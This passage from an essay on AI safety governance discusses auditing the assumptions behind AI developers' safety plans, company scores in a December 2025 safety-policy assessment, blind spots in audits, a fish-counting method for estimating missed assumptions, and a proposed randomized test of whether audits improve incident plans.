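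This claim doesn't cover an AI system whose first serious incident is a catastrophe, or one that a criminal runs from a downloaded copy. It is still a good reason to pass the law, because reporting costs less than most safety measures and the conditions the claim depends on may hold for several years. But it doesn't justify postponing defences against faster or more widely available AI.

### How openly companies state their assumptions

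One criterion in the December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues comes close to the rule that Barnett and Thiergart propose. The assessors checked whether each company had stated the assumptions that its assurance processes need to work. These processes are meant to provide evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities.

Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, which on this scale means at most a bare acknowledgement. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. It recognised that its assurance depends on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, but didn't set them out for each process.

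The companies also did poorly overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved research problems.

The scores are limited evidence. Stelling and colleagues borrowed their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and assessed only the companies' formal safety policies. Google DeepMind stated its assumption of gradual growth in a research paper, so it didn't count. The assessors' organisation, SaferAI, had helped the company G42 write its policy, which came third. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, too late for the assessment.

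Formal policies still deserve this attention, because laws increasingly rely on them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This may discourage developers from writing down doubtful assumptions, since critics and their lawyers could quote them. If every developer had to declare its assumptions, the honest ones would not look worse than the rest.

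### What an audit can miss

Auditors can share the blind spots of the people they audit. Dewar recounts that in 1940 American officers met to imagine events that might lead to war, and when one suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, the others dismissed it. Reverse stress testing doesn't remove these blind spots. Pielichata (2026) reports in *Crisis?* that the European Central Bank let its 110 banks imagine any geopolitical crisis they liked, but some focused mainly on tariffs.

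Dewar suggests showing the list of assumptions to people who think differently, with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". This invites a newcomer to add something that seems obvious. He reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions emerge this way.

Two teams that work separately can also estimate how much both have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Then

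estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different assumptions between them, so about 5 are probably still missing. But if the teams have similar training, they will tend to find the same assumptions and miss the same ones. If they had 14 assumptions in common instead of 10, they would have found 21 different assumptions and estimated a total of about 21, and they would wrongly conclude that the list was nearly complete. Two groups of former AI company employees who use the same AI model to search for gaps, for example, aren't really independent.

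No team can finish the list. A kitchen strike, a mudslide or a meteorite could ruin even the dinner. Dewar accepts this and aims only to make a plan respond to its major uncertainties. He thinks planners should concentrate on the assumptions they chose to make, because surprises from those are the easiest to avoid. That is reasonable for a company choosing a supplier, but a failure that an AI developer didn't list could be catastrophic, so the developer also needs wide safety margins and the ability to stop.

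An audit can create false assurance. Officials who read that experts have examined a law's assumptions may worry about it less, even if the experts found serious problems. Barnett and Thiergart hope that a rigorous list of assumptions will instead reduce any false sense of security. They may be right when readers see the unproven assumptions, but a minister who sees only the word "audited" on a summary will learn nothing about them. Auditors could refuse to award a pass, put the weakest assumption in the first line of their report, and give the report an expiry date.

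### Do audits improve plans?

There is reasonable evidence that audits uncover hidden assumptions. According to Dewar and colleagues, assumption-based planning typically finds at least one or two assumptions that are unstated, load-bearing and vulnerable. The European Central Bank's exercise also found weaknesses in some banks' own plans.

There is much less evidence that organisations then do better. Late in 2000, Dewar and colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. In 1987, Dewar's team found that a proposed military doctrine relied on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this, but the United States kept its lead, so there was no chance to see whether the change would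 have helped.

RAND judged the method by whether planners found it useful. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that nobody could prove its value in the short term, and that following one plan over time could prove it only if a competing plan ran in parallel. But planners might well find a method useful because it makes them feel prepared. Researchers who use robust decision making also say its effects still need a more thorough evaluation.

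AI companies could supply the parallel plans that RAND lacked. Several teams could each write a response to the same kind of incident. Half of them, chosen at random, would audit their assumptions first. To keep the comparison fair, the other teams would get the same amount of extra time to improve their plans however they liked. People who had seen none of the plans would then design the simulated emergency, and judges who didn't know which teams had done an audit would compare the results.
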